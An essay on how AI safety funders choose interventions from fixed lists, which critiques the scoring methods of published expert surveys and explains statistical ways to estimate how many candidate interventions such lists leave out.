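# Prioritising AI safety work from a fixed list of known interventions

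## What it means to choose from a fixed list

AI safety is the effort to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do, from ordinary misuse to the loss of human control over very capable systems. For example, researchers study how AI models arrive at their answers, governments write rules for the companies that train the models, and charities pay to educate people who may later do either job. An *intervention* is anything of this kind that a person or organisation could do or fund. Money and skilled people are scarce, so someone has to decide which interventions come first. They usually take an existing list, score every item and choose those with the highest scores.

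A *candidate* is an intervention described well enough to score. A *fixed list* is a set of candidates that the decision-makers settle before scoring and do not extend during it. *Scoring* means estimating how good the listed candidates are, and *generation* means producing candidates that are not yet on the list.

### The ideal calculation and its rough substitutes

The textbook recipe for a rational choice begins with a list too, but a complete one. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a review of decision research that the US Department of Defense paid for, gives the steps. Write down every feasible action. For each action, write down every possible consequence, and judge how good or bad it would be and how likely it is. Then multiply each consequence's value (u) by its probability (p) and add up the results:

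expected value of an action = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The right choice is the action with the highest total.

Nobody can work out the best possible choice of AI safety work. The economist Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists what this would require: knowledge of all the alternatives, knowledge of what would follow from each, settled views on how much those consequences matter, and a single scale on which to compare them. Simon had seen this approach fail even for playgrounds. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, the school board and the public works department ran the city's recreation facilities together, and their heads kept disagreeing over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics books, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because they had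 no measurable relation between spending and results, and because one manager saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city while the other saw it as a place for supervised play.

Simon observed that when people cannot connect their final goal to particular actions, they judge the actions against lesser goals that they can connect. A funder who wants to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe is worse off than the playground managers, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to learn what prevents them.

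Three criteria commonly do the job of the lesser goals: *importance* (how much success would help), *tractability* (how far extra effort would get) and *neglectedness* (how little is being done already). Holden Karnofsky developed them around 2013 for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and Owen Cotton-Barratt produced a quantitative version in late 2014. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses that version, with the names "scale" and "solvability" for the first two criteria. Its definitions are ratios:

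- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra person or dollar. That is the number a funder wants.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* says that estimating impact directly is sensible where the data exist, as they often do in health. Direct estimates become extremely hard for political advocacy, original research, and fields with no known or well-studied interventions. Most AI safety work is advocacy or original research, so its impact is extremely hard to estimate directly.

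The substitutes have faults of their own, and two criticisms concern how to score. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* describes how a single observation can count three times. If few people work on something, it scores well on neglectedness, but it may also score well on importance, because the problem remains serious, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the promising approaches. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives the third criterion more weight than it deserves.

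### Five interventions and a sixth

80,000 Hours scores on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that scores add instead of multiplying. The charity built the scale to compare whole problems, such as global health and factory farming, but the arithmetic works for single interventions as well. Suppose a funder has five candidates, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Total |
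|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research into the internal workings of AI models | 12 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| Outside testing of models before release | 12 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| A treaty limiting the largest training runs | 13 | 0 | 7 | 20 |
| Fellowships for new safety researchers | 10 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| Legal advice for AI company staff who report hazards | 8 | 4 | 10 | 22 |

On the charity's scale, an importance score of 10 means that complete success would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.01%. A tractability score of 6 means that doubling the effort would achieve a tenth of that success. A neglectedness score of 8 corresponds to about 100 full-time staff, or $10 million a year.

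Fellowships rank first by a small margin. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call, so a careful funder would investigate further. Suppose she hires assessors, who find that fellowships deserve 22 and outside testing does deserve 23. Because of this better scoring, she switches to outside testing, and her money does about three times as much good as it would have done if spent on fellowships.

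Suppose a colleague suggests a scheme in which AI companies tell one another, in confidence, about their near misses. It scores 12 for importance, 6 for tractability and 10 for neglectedness, a total of 28. Only ten people work on this, so one more adds a tenth to the effort. If doubling the effort would achieve 10% of success, a tenth more should achieve about 1%, and 1% of a 0.1% cut in extinction risk is 0.001%. One extra person on fellowships, at their original score of 24, gives 0.00001%, a hundred times less. 80,000 Hours warns against relying on absolute figures like these, and doubts that real differences between problems are as large as its scores imply. But even if the advantage were a tenth as large, an extra person would still achieve ten times more on the scheme than on fellowships.

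Better scoring of the first five candidates could not have found the sixth. A funder who picks from the list gets at most the largest of the five true values, even if she knows every value exactly. Scoring more accurately can help her pick the best listed candidate, but only adding a candidate can raise the maximum. The scores also would not have shown her that a candidate was missing, because the first five compare with one another in the same way whether or not a sixth exists.

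The colleague's idea scores 28 only because the example was designed that way. It could have scored 15, as perhaps most ideas missing from a sensible list would. In that case, the funder would have spent time on it that she could have spent comparing fellowships with testing. How often a missing idea would score 28 is an empirical question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

### Where the options come from

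Standard decision theory does not resolve the funder's difficulty because it starts from a complete list. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, by Gaifman and Liu, summarises Leonard Savage's classic 1954 system as resting on a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts and a ranking of the acts. The decision-maker ranks these acts but never adds a new one. *Decision Theory*, a 1994 introduction for students by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, calls a set of alternatives *open* if the decision-maker can still discover or invent new members and *closed* if she can't. Hansson writes that open sets are very common in life, but that theorists commonly assume closed ones because an open set does not in general allow a definitive solution.

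This leaves out most of what deciding involves. In 1960 Simon divided decisions into three phases, which Hansson quotes: *intelligence* (finding occasions for a decision), *design* (finding possible courses of action) and *choice* among them. Simon thought executives spent the largest part of their time on design and only a small part on choice. Henry Mintzberg and two co-authors later studied 25 decision processes in organisations, and the phase corresponding to design dominated in 21 of them. Hansson considers the theorists' near-total neglect of the earlier phases a serious charge against them, but he offers the partial defence that choice is what makes the process a decision.

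The phases overlap in practice. Hansson cites evidence from Eberhard Witte that people cannot help developing alternatives as they gather information. So the funder's assessors might well have thought of the near-miss scheme while studying outside testing. They would then have been generating options as well as assessing them, but they could not have added the scheme to a truly fixed list.

Psychologists have also mostly given people their options. In a typical experiment the participant presses one of several buttons, whereas someone who has just missed a train has to work out what she could do with the next hour. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action, and option generation as the forming of such representations. Whether something is an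 option therefore depends on what the person has in mind. Someone who plans to see a painting tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be closed, has an option with zero feasibility. If a feasible action never occurs to her, it isn't an option and she can never act on it. Options don't have to be original, so remembering the coffee bar near the station counts as generating one.

In *Designing alternatives in decision problems*, Colorni and Tsoukiàs point out that textbooks and articles in operational research, the mathematical study of how to run things well, tend to open with the words "given a set A of alternatives". If everything in A is bad, the best member of A is bad too. They surveyed about fifty years of literature, not exhaustively, and concluded that the field has sophisticated methods for choosing among solutions but no formal tools for generating them. That conclusion is slightly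 too strong, because they also describe a technique from the 1980s, modelling to generate alternatives, that starts from one workable solution and searches for others that perform about as well but look very different. However, it can only search within the variables that the analyst has already written down.

They propose treating the construction of A as a decision problem in its own right, repeated until the client is satisfied. In one of their examples, Alice has submitted a paper to a conference. She can buy a cheap flight now and lose the money if the organisers reject the paper, or wait and pay a high price. She dislikes both options. Once she separates committing to a price from buying the ticket, she finds a third option, which is to pay a small fee to hold the low fare until she hears. The method is neat, but it starts with Alice's displeasure, and the funder with a 24 at the top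 of her list has no such prompt. People are also poor at noticing gaps unaided. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches* reports that they struggle to produce complete lists of options and consequences, and that they are not very sensitive to what is missing from somebody else's list.

### Why an option is missing

An intervention can be absent from a list for different reasons. It may be an *unlisted option*, which somebody has thought of but which never reached the people who drew up the list. The near-miss scheme, for example, could have been described in a journal on industrial accidents. Or it may be an *unconceived option*, which nobody has thought of. (Kalis and colleagues would call this a possibility, because in their vocabulary an option exists only once someone has it in mind.) Reading widely and asking around can turn up an unlisted option, but somebody has to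 invent an unconceived one. Mintzberg and his co-authors made much the same distinction within the design phase, between searching for ready-made solutions and developing new ones.

People also leave some options out on purpose. A foundation may decide in advance to support only technical research, which removes the treaty from its list before anyone scores it. Hansson calls this voluntary closure, and distinguishes it from closure that others or circumstances impose, as when the law bars a charity from campaigning. Most deliberate omissions are sensible. Kalis and colleagues note that nobody deciding what to do wants a list that includes standing on her head, buying seven cans of tomatoes and buying eight. But searching for new ideas won't correct a mistaken omission of this kind, because the option is already known. Somebody has to check whether the reason for leaving it out still holds.

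Stopping the search is also a deliberate omission, and it can be the right one. Hansson's example is nuclear waste, where the best disposal method may be found the year after a country buries its stock. The country can bury the waste anyway, store it temporarily while engineers look for a better method, or bury it so that it can be retrieved. Waiting is a poor choice if the problem grows worse with time, if the search is expensive, or if people are likely to abandon the search halfway. Those conditions are easy to imagine in AI safety, and they are a good reason to act on the existing list. Funders can often choose a reversible option too, such as a one-year grant, which is easier to undo than a treaty.

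### Missing problems and unforeseen consequences

Two other kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse with a missing intervention. One is the failure to recognise a serious moral problem. In *Moral Progress and Cause X* (2016), the philosopher William MacAskill observed that Aristotle spent his life thinking about how to live ethically and never saw that keeping slaves might be wrong. Every generation has had blind spots of that size, so ours probably has them too. MacAskill used "Cause X" to mean a moral problem that is among the most important of our time, but that we either have not yet clearly conceptualised or know about and have set aside for bad reasons.

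The EA Forum's *Cause X* page adds the argument that there are very many possible causes and people have only recently begun to explore them systematically, though it treats the existence of Cause X as an open question. This argument applies fairly well to interventions, but the argument from moral blindness applies less well because a funder can care about the right problem and still overlook a good way to address it.

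How a problem ranks against other problems depends partly on which interventions are known. When 80,000 Hours judges how solvable a problem is, it looks for the best interventions and evaluates those. If a good intervention exists that nobody has thought of, the problem therefore looks less solvable than it is, and may be ranked lower before anyone draws up a list of interventions.

Missing interventions can also be confused with unforeseen consequences, which matter more to arguments about caution than to arguments about lists. Hansson imagines a proposal to release a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better than the common kind. Even if scientists answered every specific worry about erosion or disease, it would still be reasonable to fear an effect that nobody had considered. Here the action is known, but its results are only partly known. Decision theorists usually set out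 a choice as a table, with a row for each action and a column for each state the world might turn out to be in. An unforeseen consequence is a wrong or incomplete entry in an existing row, which assessors might correct if they study the row for long enough. They can't study a missing intervention until someone adds a row for it.

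## How lists of AI safety interventions are made and scored

The rows in such a table usually come from other people's published work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they made one list of interventions. They wanted to tell funders which technical research would reduce harm from AI the most for each extra dollar. Good overviews of the field already existed, but none ranked its parts.

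### From one review to 105 research areas

The team took its first set of research areas from recent literature, mainly from a 2024 review of the safety problems of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) by Usman Anwar and co-authors. It kept an area only if the work was technical and acted on a model or its immediate surroundings, such as the hardware that runs it or the tools that monitor it. Hansson calls this voluntary closure. It is defensible here because a machine-learning researcher can compare two ways of monitoring a model much better than she can compare either with a treaty. But a funder who reads the ranking should remember that it deliberately excludes AI policy.

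The team then spent about three weeks in late 2024 consulting around 15 experts, one at a time. The experts proposed additions, removals and changes, and the team decided which to accept, balancing good coverage against the need to keep the questionnaire manageable. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories. One area is *debate*, in which AI models criticise each other's reasoning and a person judges which argued better.

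To score the areas, the team mainly invited first authors from the few publications they had picked to illustrate each area, along with some co-authors. The same literature therefore supplied both the candidate areas and many of the judges, and researchers whose subject wasn't on the list were less likely to be invited. The team tried to correct for this through further literature searches and personal recommendations, and later wrote to 45 more people in categories with few responses. In all, they invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 scored at least one area.

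Respondents chose the categories they knew about. They then rated the areas in them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra targeted investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

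The ranking multiplies the two averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. Neglectedness has no separate score, but the tractability question is about extra money, so a careful respondent would give a lower score to an area that already has plenty of funding.

The ratings measure how strongly respondents agree with a statement, not how much good they expect. A respondent could strongly agree that an area would significantly reduce the risk whether she expected it to cut the risk by half or by a tenth. The highest promise score is less than five times the lowest. The survey can therefore rank areas, but it couldn't show that one was a hundred times better than another, even if every respondent knew it.

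### What dropped out along the way

The 53 respondents supplied 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per area, but distributed them very unevenly. O'Brien and colleagues excluded any area with fewer than three ratings on either question. This removed 29 of the 105 areas, including every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. It also removed methods for preventing AI from concentrating power and tests of whether AI can do AI research by itself.

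Leaving these 29 areas out of the ranking was reasonable because an average of two ratings means very little. They are missing because too few of the right people answered a questionnaire that first went out four days before Christmas, not because anyone had judged them to be poor. Of the respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, which may be why ethics and privacy did so badly. An appendix lists the 29 areas, and a funder should treat them as unscored.

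The definition of tractability also lowers the ranking of other areas. Access control and interface hardening, which means making a model's internal parameters difficult to reach and copy, averaged 4.75 for importance, and only two of the 76 remaining areas scored higher. It averaged 2.75 for tractability and came 44th. The low tractability score could mean that nobody knows how to do this work well. It could also mean that the work needs, say, $200 million and six years, in which case a respondent should disagree that $10 million over two years would make much difference, even if the full investment would be a good one. To address this problem, the paper lists access control and eight other areas in a separate table of long-term opportunities and suggests that governments pay for the more expensive ones. Someone who reads only the main ranking will miss that table.

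Very few people scored the top areas. Three people rated the importance of the leading area, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, and all gave it a 5. Four rated its tractability. Three people rated the second area, tests of whether models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and four rated the third, tests for deception and related behaviour. If a fourth person had given the leading area a 3 for importance, its average importance would have fallen from 5 to 4.5, its promise from 21.25 to 19.13, and its rank from first to joint fourth.

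*Scoring noise* is the random error that separates a candidate's score from its true value. It is largest when few people score a candidate, and it tends to push such candidates towards the top or bottom of a ranking. The survey's results fit that pattern. Of the eight areas with only three importance ratings, three finished in the top 12 of the 76 and five in the bottom nine. The low scores could also reflect real opinion, because four of those five areas belong to one category, the theory of deep learning, and the same few people may have thought little of all four. By contrast, 16 people rated the area in sixth place, methods for uncovering a model's hidden or unmeasured abilities, and they largely agreed. A funder could reasonably trust that sixth place more than any of the top three.

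There is also a discrepancy in how the authors chose their 15 "most promising" areas. They write that they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions. Two of the published 15 fall short on tractability, and two areas that pass on both questions are absent:

| Area | Rank by promise | Importance | Tractability | Averages at least 4 on both | In the published 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
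| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | No | Yes |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | No | Yes |
| Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 16 | 4.00 | 4.25 | Yes | No |
| Pluralistic value alignment | 19 | 4.00 | 4.00 | Yes | No |

Exactly 15 areas meet the stated cut-off, but the published table instead shows the 15 with the highest promise scores. The area in 12th place also appears in the table of important areas where progress would be hard. The error affects only the lower part of the table, and with so few raters the difference between 12th and 16th place means little. Still, a funder who used the table as a shortlist would consider two areas that fail the cut-off and miss two that meet it.

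After each category, respondents were asked whether any important areas were missing. They suggested 16 further research directions, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that their list therefore didn't cover all the work already under way. None of these unlisted options received a score. That is hard to avoid in a survey of this design. If the 40th respondent suggests a new area, the first 39 have already finished, and it would be hard to go back to them because they answered anonymously. The authors write that future surveys should let respondents add areas, and they would like to run one that stays open and changes continuously.

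The survey paper reasonably describes its results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. It also reports that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, and describes this as a strong signal for funders. The signal seems weak to me only because respondents were rating fields they had chosen to work in, and any researcher might say the same of their own subject.

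### A workshop with room for additions

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a more recent exercise, made it easier to add candidates. It set out to rank projects for protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, and for containing AI agents that might attack the computers they run on. Most of the lead authors work at RAND, a research institute, or Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models.

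The researchers invited 30 senior experts to an interview, and five accepted. Two researchers looked for recurring ideas in the interview notes, which fed into a preliminary list of 60 projects. Then 14 people from industry, government and civil society met for a workshop. They received the list in advance and began by brainstorming projects that weren't on it. After the researchers merged the duplicates, the participants scored 68 projects, eight more than were on the preliminary list.

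Because the brainstorming came before the scoring, new ideas were scored in the same way as the original 60, whereas the 16 directions that came out of the 2025 survey arrived too late for this. The list was fixed by the time scoring began, so the participants all compared the same 68 interventions. But they had just read the original list when they brainstormed, so their new ideas may well have been variations on it.

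Gekker and colleagues also tried to measure how much better some projects are than others. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the team then replaced those ratings with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers searched for existing work on it, ignoring anything too small to make substantial progress. The final score combines all three:

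cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+1" stands for the new project. If one effort already exists, the new project is assigned half of the value, and if nine exist, it is assigned a tenth. This accounts for neglectedness only crudely, because a small non-profit and a large government programme each count as one effort. Secret work inside companies and governments isn't counted unless the researchers happened to hear about it.

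The wider scale avoids one weakness of the 2025 survey, but its scores depend mostly on how many people gave a 5, so they are sensitive to how freely each participant gives top marks. When one of 14 participants changes a rating from 4 to 5, the average rises by 6.4 points, which would have lifted the project in tenth place for importance to fifth. The authors acknowledge that their scale may amplify extreme ratings.

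Dividing by effort and existing work changes the order substantially. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI models came first for importance, with 46.89, but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. An online hub of security guides and training materials had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29, but scored 8.75 for importance. The hub therefore looks about 13 times as cost-effective as the strategy, despite looking about a fifth as important. The authors publish the leaders on both measures, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the formula. As in the 2025 survey, though, a published table doesn't quite match its title. The ten "most cost-effective" areas leave out the project with the second-highest score, protocols for auditing AI companies, which appears in the importance table instead.

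The two exercises agree on at least one intervention, *confidential computing*, which uses special hardware to keep a model's code and parameters secret even while the model is running. In the 2025 survey it averaged 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability. In the workshop it came fourth for importance but had one of the lowest published cost-effectiveness scores. Different experts using different scales found it valuable but difficult, which is some evidence that the scores reflect more than who happened to take part. However, the workshop's top project for importance, the deterrence strategy, could not have appeared in the 2025 survey because it is policy.

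The people who write a list can also have something to gain from it. Irregular sells security testing and auditing, and the authors disclose that several of their recommendations could expand its market. Outside experts did the scoring, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method could favour the authors' interests. These precautions are sensible, but scorers can only choose among the projects they are given, and the first 60 came from interviews held by researchers from Irregular and RAND.

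### A funder's list and one reviewer's search

A funder can fix a list without publishing scores. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research over five months. *A Call for AI Safety Research* names 21 research areas. It marks eight with a star, as favourites, and three with a dagger, to warn applicants that the bar will be high. The funder expected to support some work outside the 21 areas but to give priority to applications within them. It acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and it didn't present those areas as the most important in the field.

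One of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the detailed guide for applicants, is "new moonshots", meaning entirely new approaches to aligning AI that is far more capable than people. (To *align* an AI system is to make it pursue the goals its developers intend.) The guide says so little work has gone into this problem that there may be valuable research agendas the funder hasn't heard of. It also marks the area with a dagger, asks applicants for a strong track record in a similarly difficult field, and encourages them to apply under a different heading if they can.

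Conceptual research into the risks of powerful AI is also marked with a dagger, even though the guide suggests that a lack of conceptual progress may be holding back new research agendas. So new candidate interventions might come from two of the three areas the funder discouraged.

There are good reasons for this. Open Philanthropy writes that moonshots have failed to make clear progress, and that it may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. A funder that can't judge proposals will waste money on bad ones, and an open invitation attracts plenty of those. Open Philanthropy also offered "planning grants" of three or six months for developing promising moonshots into full proposals, which is a cheap way to turn a rough idea into something an evaluator can score. Even so, the call was much better suited to finding good projects within known areas than to finding new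 areas.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Michael Dickens to review the whole field of AI safety and governance and find neglected interventions. He had three months, so he narrowed the task to two areas before listing any ideas: advocacy for policies that reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and making sure that very capable AI turns out well for animals. He then drew up a long list of projects in these areas, noting how each might work and who was already doing it. His top four include drafting legislation and talking to policymakers about extinction risk.

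Dickens gave several reasons for not looking for new technical research. He believed technical work receives much more money than policy work, though he said he made no serious attempt to measure the difference. He doubted he was well placed to spot underfunded research and thought he was unlikely to end up recommending any. He also pointed out that many grantmakers already look for neglected technical directions, citing four recent calls for proposals.

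These reasons are sound for someone with three months and little technical background. But one of the four calls for proposals is Open Philanthropy's, which gave priority to 21 areas that its evaluators mostly knew already. Dickens left the search for new technical ideas to funders, while Open Philanthropy waited for applicants to bring them and steered those applicants towards its own list. Everyone involved can act sensibly and still leave the search to someone else. The other three funders may be doing the same, or one of them may be searching very well, and the number of calls doesn't show which.

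### Why the same areas keep coming back

People new to a field usually join work that is already under way, because that is where the supervisors, jobs and grants are. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that research agendas also compete for people, and that those that attract the most are mostly the ones on which it is easy to make progress, whether or not they address the problems that matter most. He compares this to the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that's where the light is. Wentworth had hoped that alignment researchers would come to agree on their basic problems and methods, and then make much faster progress, but he writes that this hope is basically dead.

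A list of research areas can favour easy problems even if nobody chose them for a bad reason. Suppose that 20 newcomers divide evenly between an easy problem and a hard one. After a year, eight of the ten on the easy problem have published a paper, and one of the ten on the hard problem has. Those eight find jobs and take on students, while most of the others move to something else. Someone who compiles a list of research areas from the literature then finds eight papers on the easy problem and one on the hard problem. If she also invites the first authors to score the list, the easy problem has eight potential judges and the hard one has one. If the ranking requires at least three ratings per problem, the hard problem can't appear in it.

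The numbers are invented, but the 2025 survey did draw on the literature for both its areas and many of its raters, and it did require three ratings. Its results also fit Wentworth's account, since nine of the 15 leading areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and the theory of deep learning came last. But the results would look much the same if evaluation were the best use of $10 million over two years and the respondents knew it. Telling the two explanations apart would require evidence on whether the top-rated work reduces risk, which a survey of the people doing that work can't provide.

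*PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety, claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They say this may be fine. Much other safety work aims at the same result less directly, and it is often debatable whether a project counts. But they think people tend to assume that a large share of the field is doing this work. A funder who assumes so too will underrate how neglected it is, and might reasonably leave it off her list.

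Other researchers share some of Wentworth's worries but find his verdict far too sweeping. They consider some of the popular work very valuable, including research on debate and other ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Even demonstrations of alarming behaviour in AI models, which contribute little to deep theory, may influence policy more than deep theory would. This reply is strong because easy work can still be useful, and a funder who scores tractability is supposed to prefer easy work when its other scores are equal. Wentworth's argument gives the funder a reason to distrust the importance scores of popular areas, but not to assume that their importance is low.

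### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

People also disagree about how much newcomers add. Researchers *stack* if their work combines, so that four times as many skilled people would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Some people in the field think alignment researchers don't stack, because anyone with enough vision and drive to do more than incremental work nearly always pursues their own direction. For example, the research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known thinkers, contribute little to each other. If this view is right, hiring more people can't make up for lost time, and the field needs many years for work that must be done in sequence.

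This could be true even if most newcomers join existing agendas, because it concerns the rare newcomer with an original idea, while the selection argument concerns everyone else. A few people would then produce most of the new candidates while the majority worked on old ones.

One reply is that researchers should go in different directions at this stage, because there are very many possible approaches, few people have a strong intuition about any of them, and nobody knows which will work. Each new direction is another chance that somebody is right, so the efforts of researchers exploring in parallel do add up. A wider first search also helps the field choose what to study in more depth later. As some directions become more promising than others, more people will join them and build on one another's work.

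The size of this benefit depends on how unequal the directions are. In a *heavy-tailed distribution*, a few items are far better than the rest and account for much of the total value. Using a simple simulation, one participant in the dispute found that the best of a sample from such a distribution improved roughly in proportion to the sample size. This requires a very heavy tail. For a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the standard example, the expected best of *n* draws grows roughly as *n* to the power 1/α. Four times as many independent directions would then make the best one almost four times as good if α were just above 1, but only twice as good if α were 2. The same participant conceded that parallel search has a limit. If every direction needs ten years to show results, a thousand people following a thousand directions will still need ten years.

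Others blame the field's habits. Researchers enjoy inventing their own concepts, and their online forums reward them for it, so they often reinvent existing ideas. In ordinary academic work, a reviewer would make them build on earlier results. According to this reply, alignment researchers would have understood agency and prediction several years sooner if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A reinvented idea looks like a new candidate for a list, so two entries with different names may be the same intervention, and a funder who backs both would then be supporting less varied work than she thinks.

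The standard itself is also open to objection, because quadrupling the number of people on a project rarely cuts the time to a quarter, especially when the project is complicated and draws on several disciplines. It would be odd to single out alignment researchers for failing to do so. It would be more useful to compare the effect of adding one person to a listed agenda with the effect of adding one person who pursues her own, but the dispute has produced only anecdotes about this, not measurements.

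Even a well-made list goes out of date quickly when people keep starting new kinds of work. O'Brien and colleagues sent out their questionnaire in December 2024 and published the results in May 2025. By then they had already identified problems that had emerged since the survey closed, including those posed by models that use extra computing power to reason before they answer.

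## Estimating how much a list leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues received 16 research directions too late to score, which proves that their list of 105 was incomplete but not how much was missing. Nobody can count unwritten ideas directly, but it is possible to estimate their number. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake from how often they catch the same one twice, and the same method works, up to a point, for interventions.

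### Comparing two lists

Suppose two people draw up lists of AI safety interventions without consulting each other. One list has 40 items, the other has 30, and 12 items are on both. The first list therefore contains 12 of the second list's 30 items, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all interventions, the first list should contain about 40% of those too. Since it has 40 items, there should be about 100 in all. In general,

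N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of items they have in common, and N is the estimated total. Together the two lists hold 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different interventions, so about 42 are on neither.

Ecologists call this *capture-recapture*. A biologist nets 40 fish, marks them and puts them back, then nets 30 and finds marks on 12. Kornish and Ulrich, who applied the method to ideas in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (2011), report that Laplace used a similar method to estimate the population of France in 1802.

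With lists this short, luck can change the estimate a lot. Nine items in common would have given 133, and 15 would have given 80. A worse problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an item on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Experts who have read the same work will have more items in common, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 200 interventions. Independent lists of 40 and 30 would have about six in common. But if both people started from the same well-known review, they might have 20 in common, and the formula would then give a total of 60. The lists would contain 50 different items, so they would seem to lack only ten when they actually lack 150.

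Fame also lowers the estimate, even when the authors have never met. Imagine 100 interventions, of which 50 are famous and have a 60% chance of being on any given list, while the other 50 are obscure and have a 10% chance. Two lists would have about 35 items each and share about 18 or 19, nearly all of them famous, so the formula would put the total at about 66. An intervention that nobody in the field would list has no effect on the estimate. The error can also go the other way. A machine-learning researcher and a lawyer might write lists of the same length with only two items in common because they know different subjects, and the formula would then give about 600.

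Published lists of AI safety work are far from independent. O'Brien and colleagues took most of their areas from the review, but they also used a taxonomy by Reuel, Bucknall and others. Bucknall is one of more than 100 contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which updates a 2025 document that O'Brien and colleagues cite. Applying the formula to the survey and the Consensus would therefore largely measure how much the two groups had read in common.

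Even when people know what a group has read, they can disagree about how much that shared reading matters. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports that the organisers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk polled attendees beforehand. Of the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize lasting power. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, recommended memos promoting this cause, and then presented the result as agreement among leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, but admitted to not having the full data. The respondents may have agreed because they were right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than 43 separate judgements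 would be, and it is little help in identifying ideas they all missed.

A funder can partly test for shared reading by commissioning a third list from outsiders, such as specialists in aviation accidents. If their list has 30 items and only four are also on the original list of 40, those two lists give an estimate of 300 interventions in total. Some of the outsiders' items may be impractical, but the gap between 100 and 300 would be a good reason to distrust the lower figure.

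### Counting repeats in one pool

Often there is only one pool of suggestions, for example the answers to an open question in a survey. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the suggestions that only one person made:

chance that the next suggestion is new ≈ suggestions made only once ÷ all suggestions

If a funder collects 200 suggestions and 50 of them occur only once, the next suggestion has about a 25% chance of being new. Any of the 200 could have arrived last, and it would have been new only if none of the other 199 matched it, which is true of 50 of them.

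The calculation takes a minute if someone has kept the duplicate suggestions. O'Brien and colleagues' footnote gives the number of different directions that respondents added, but not how many people suggested each one. If 16 people had suggested one each, the list would probably still be missing many directions. If 60 people had kept naming the same 16, the list would include nearly every direction that people like the respondents could suggest.

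Kornish and Ulrich kept the duplicates. They collected five data sets, totalling 1,368 ideas, from students on innovation courses, about half of them mid-career professionals. Each student worked alone and usually contributed five ideas. The tasks were to propose new business ventures, web-based products, classroom technologies and, in two years, physical products that would sell to college students for under $50.

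To find the repeats, 230 raters each read about 80 ideas and grouped the ones that were identical or essentially identical. Two ideas counted as the same if at least 70% of the raters who had seen both grouped them together. Surprisingly few ideas were repeated. The 232 venture ideas, for example, included 220 different ones.

They then estimated how many different ideas an unlimited number of similar students would eventually produce. If there are T possible ideas and each is equally likely to come up, the expected number of different ideas after n suggestions is

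u = T × (1 − e^(−n/T))

For the ventures, u is 220 and n is 232, which gives a T of about 2,165. The other estimates were about 2,735 for web-based products, 2,115 and 2,056 for the two sets of physical products, and 1,103 for classroom technologies, the narrowest task. The 95% interval for ventures is wide, running from 1,205 to 3,704. When Kornish and Ulrich dropped the assumption that all ideas are equally likely, the estimates rose by 4% to 10%.

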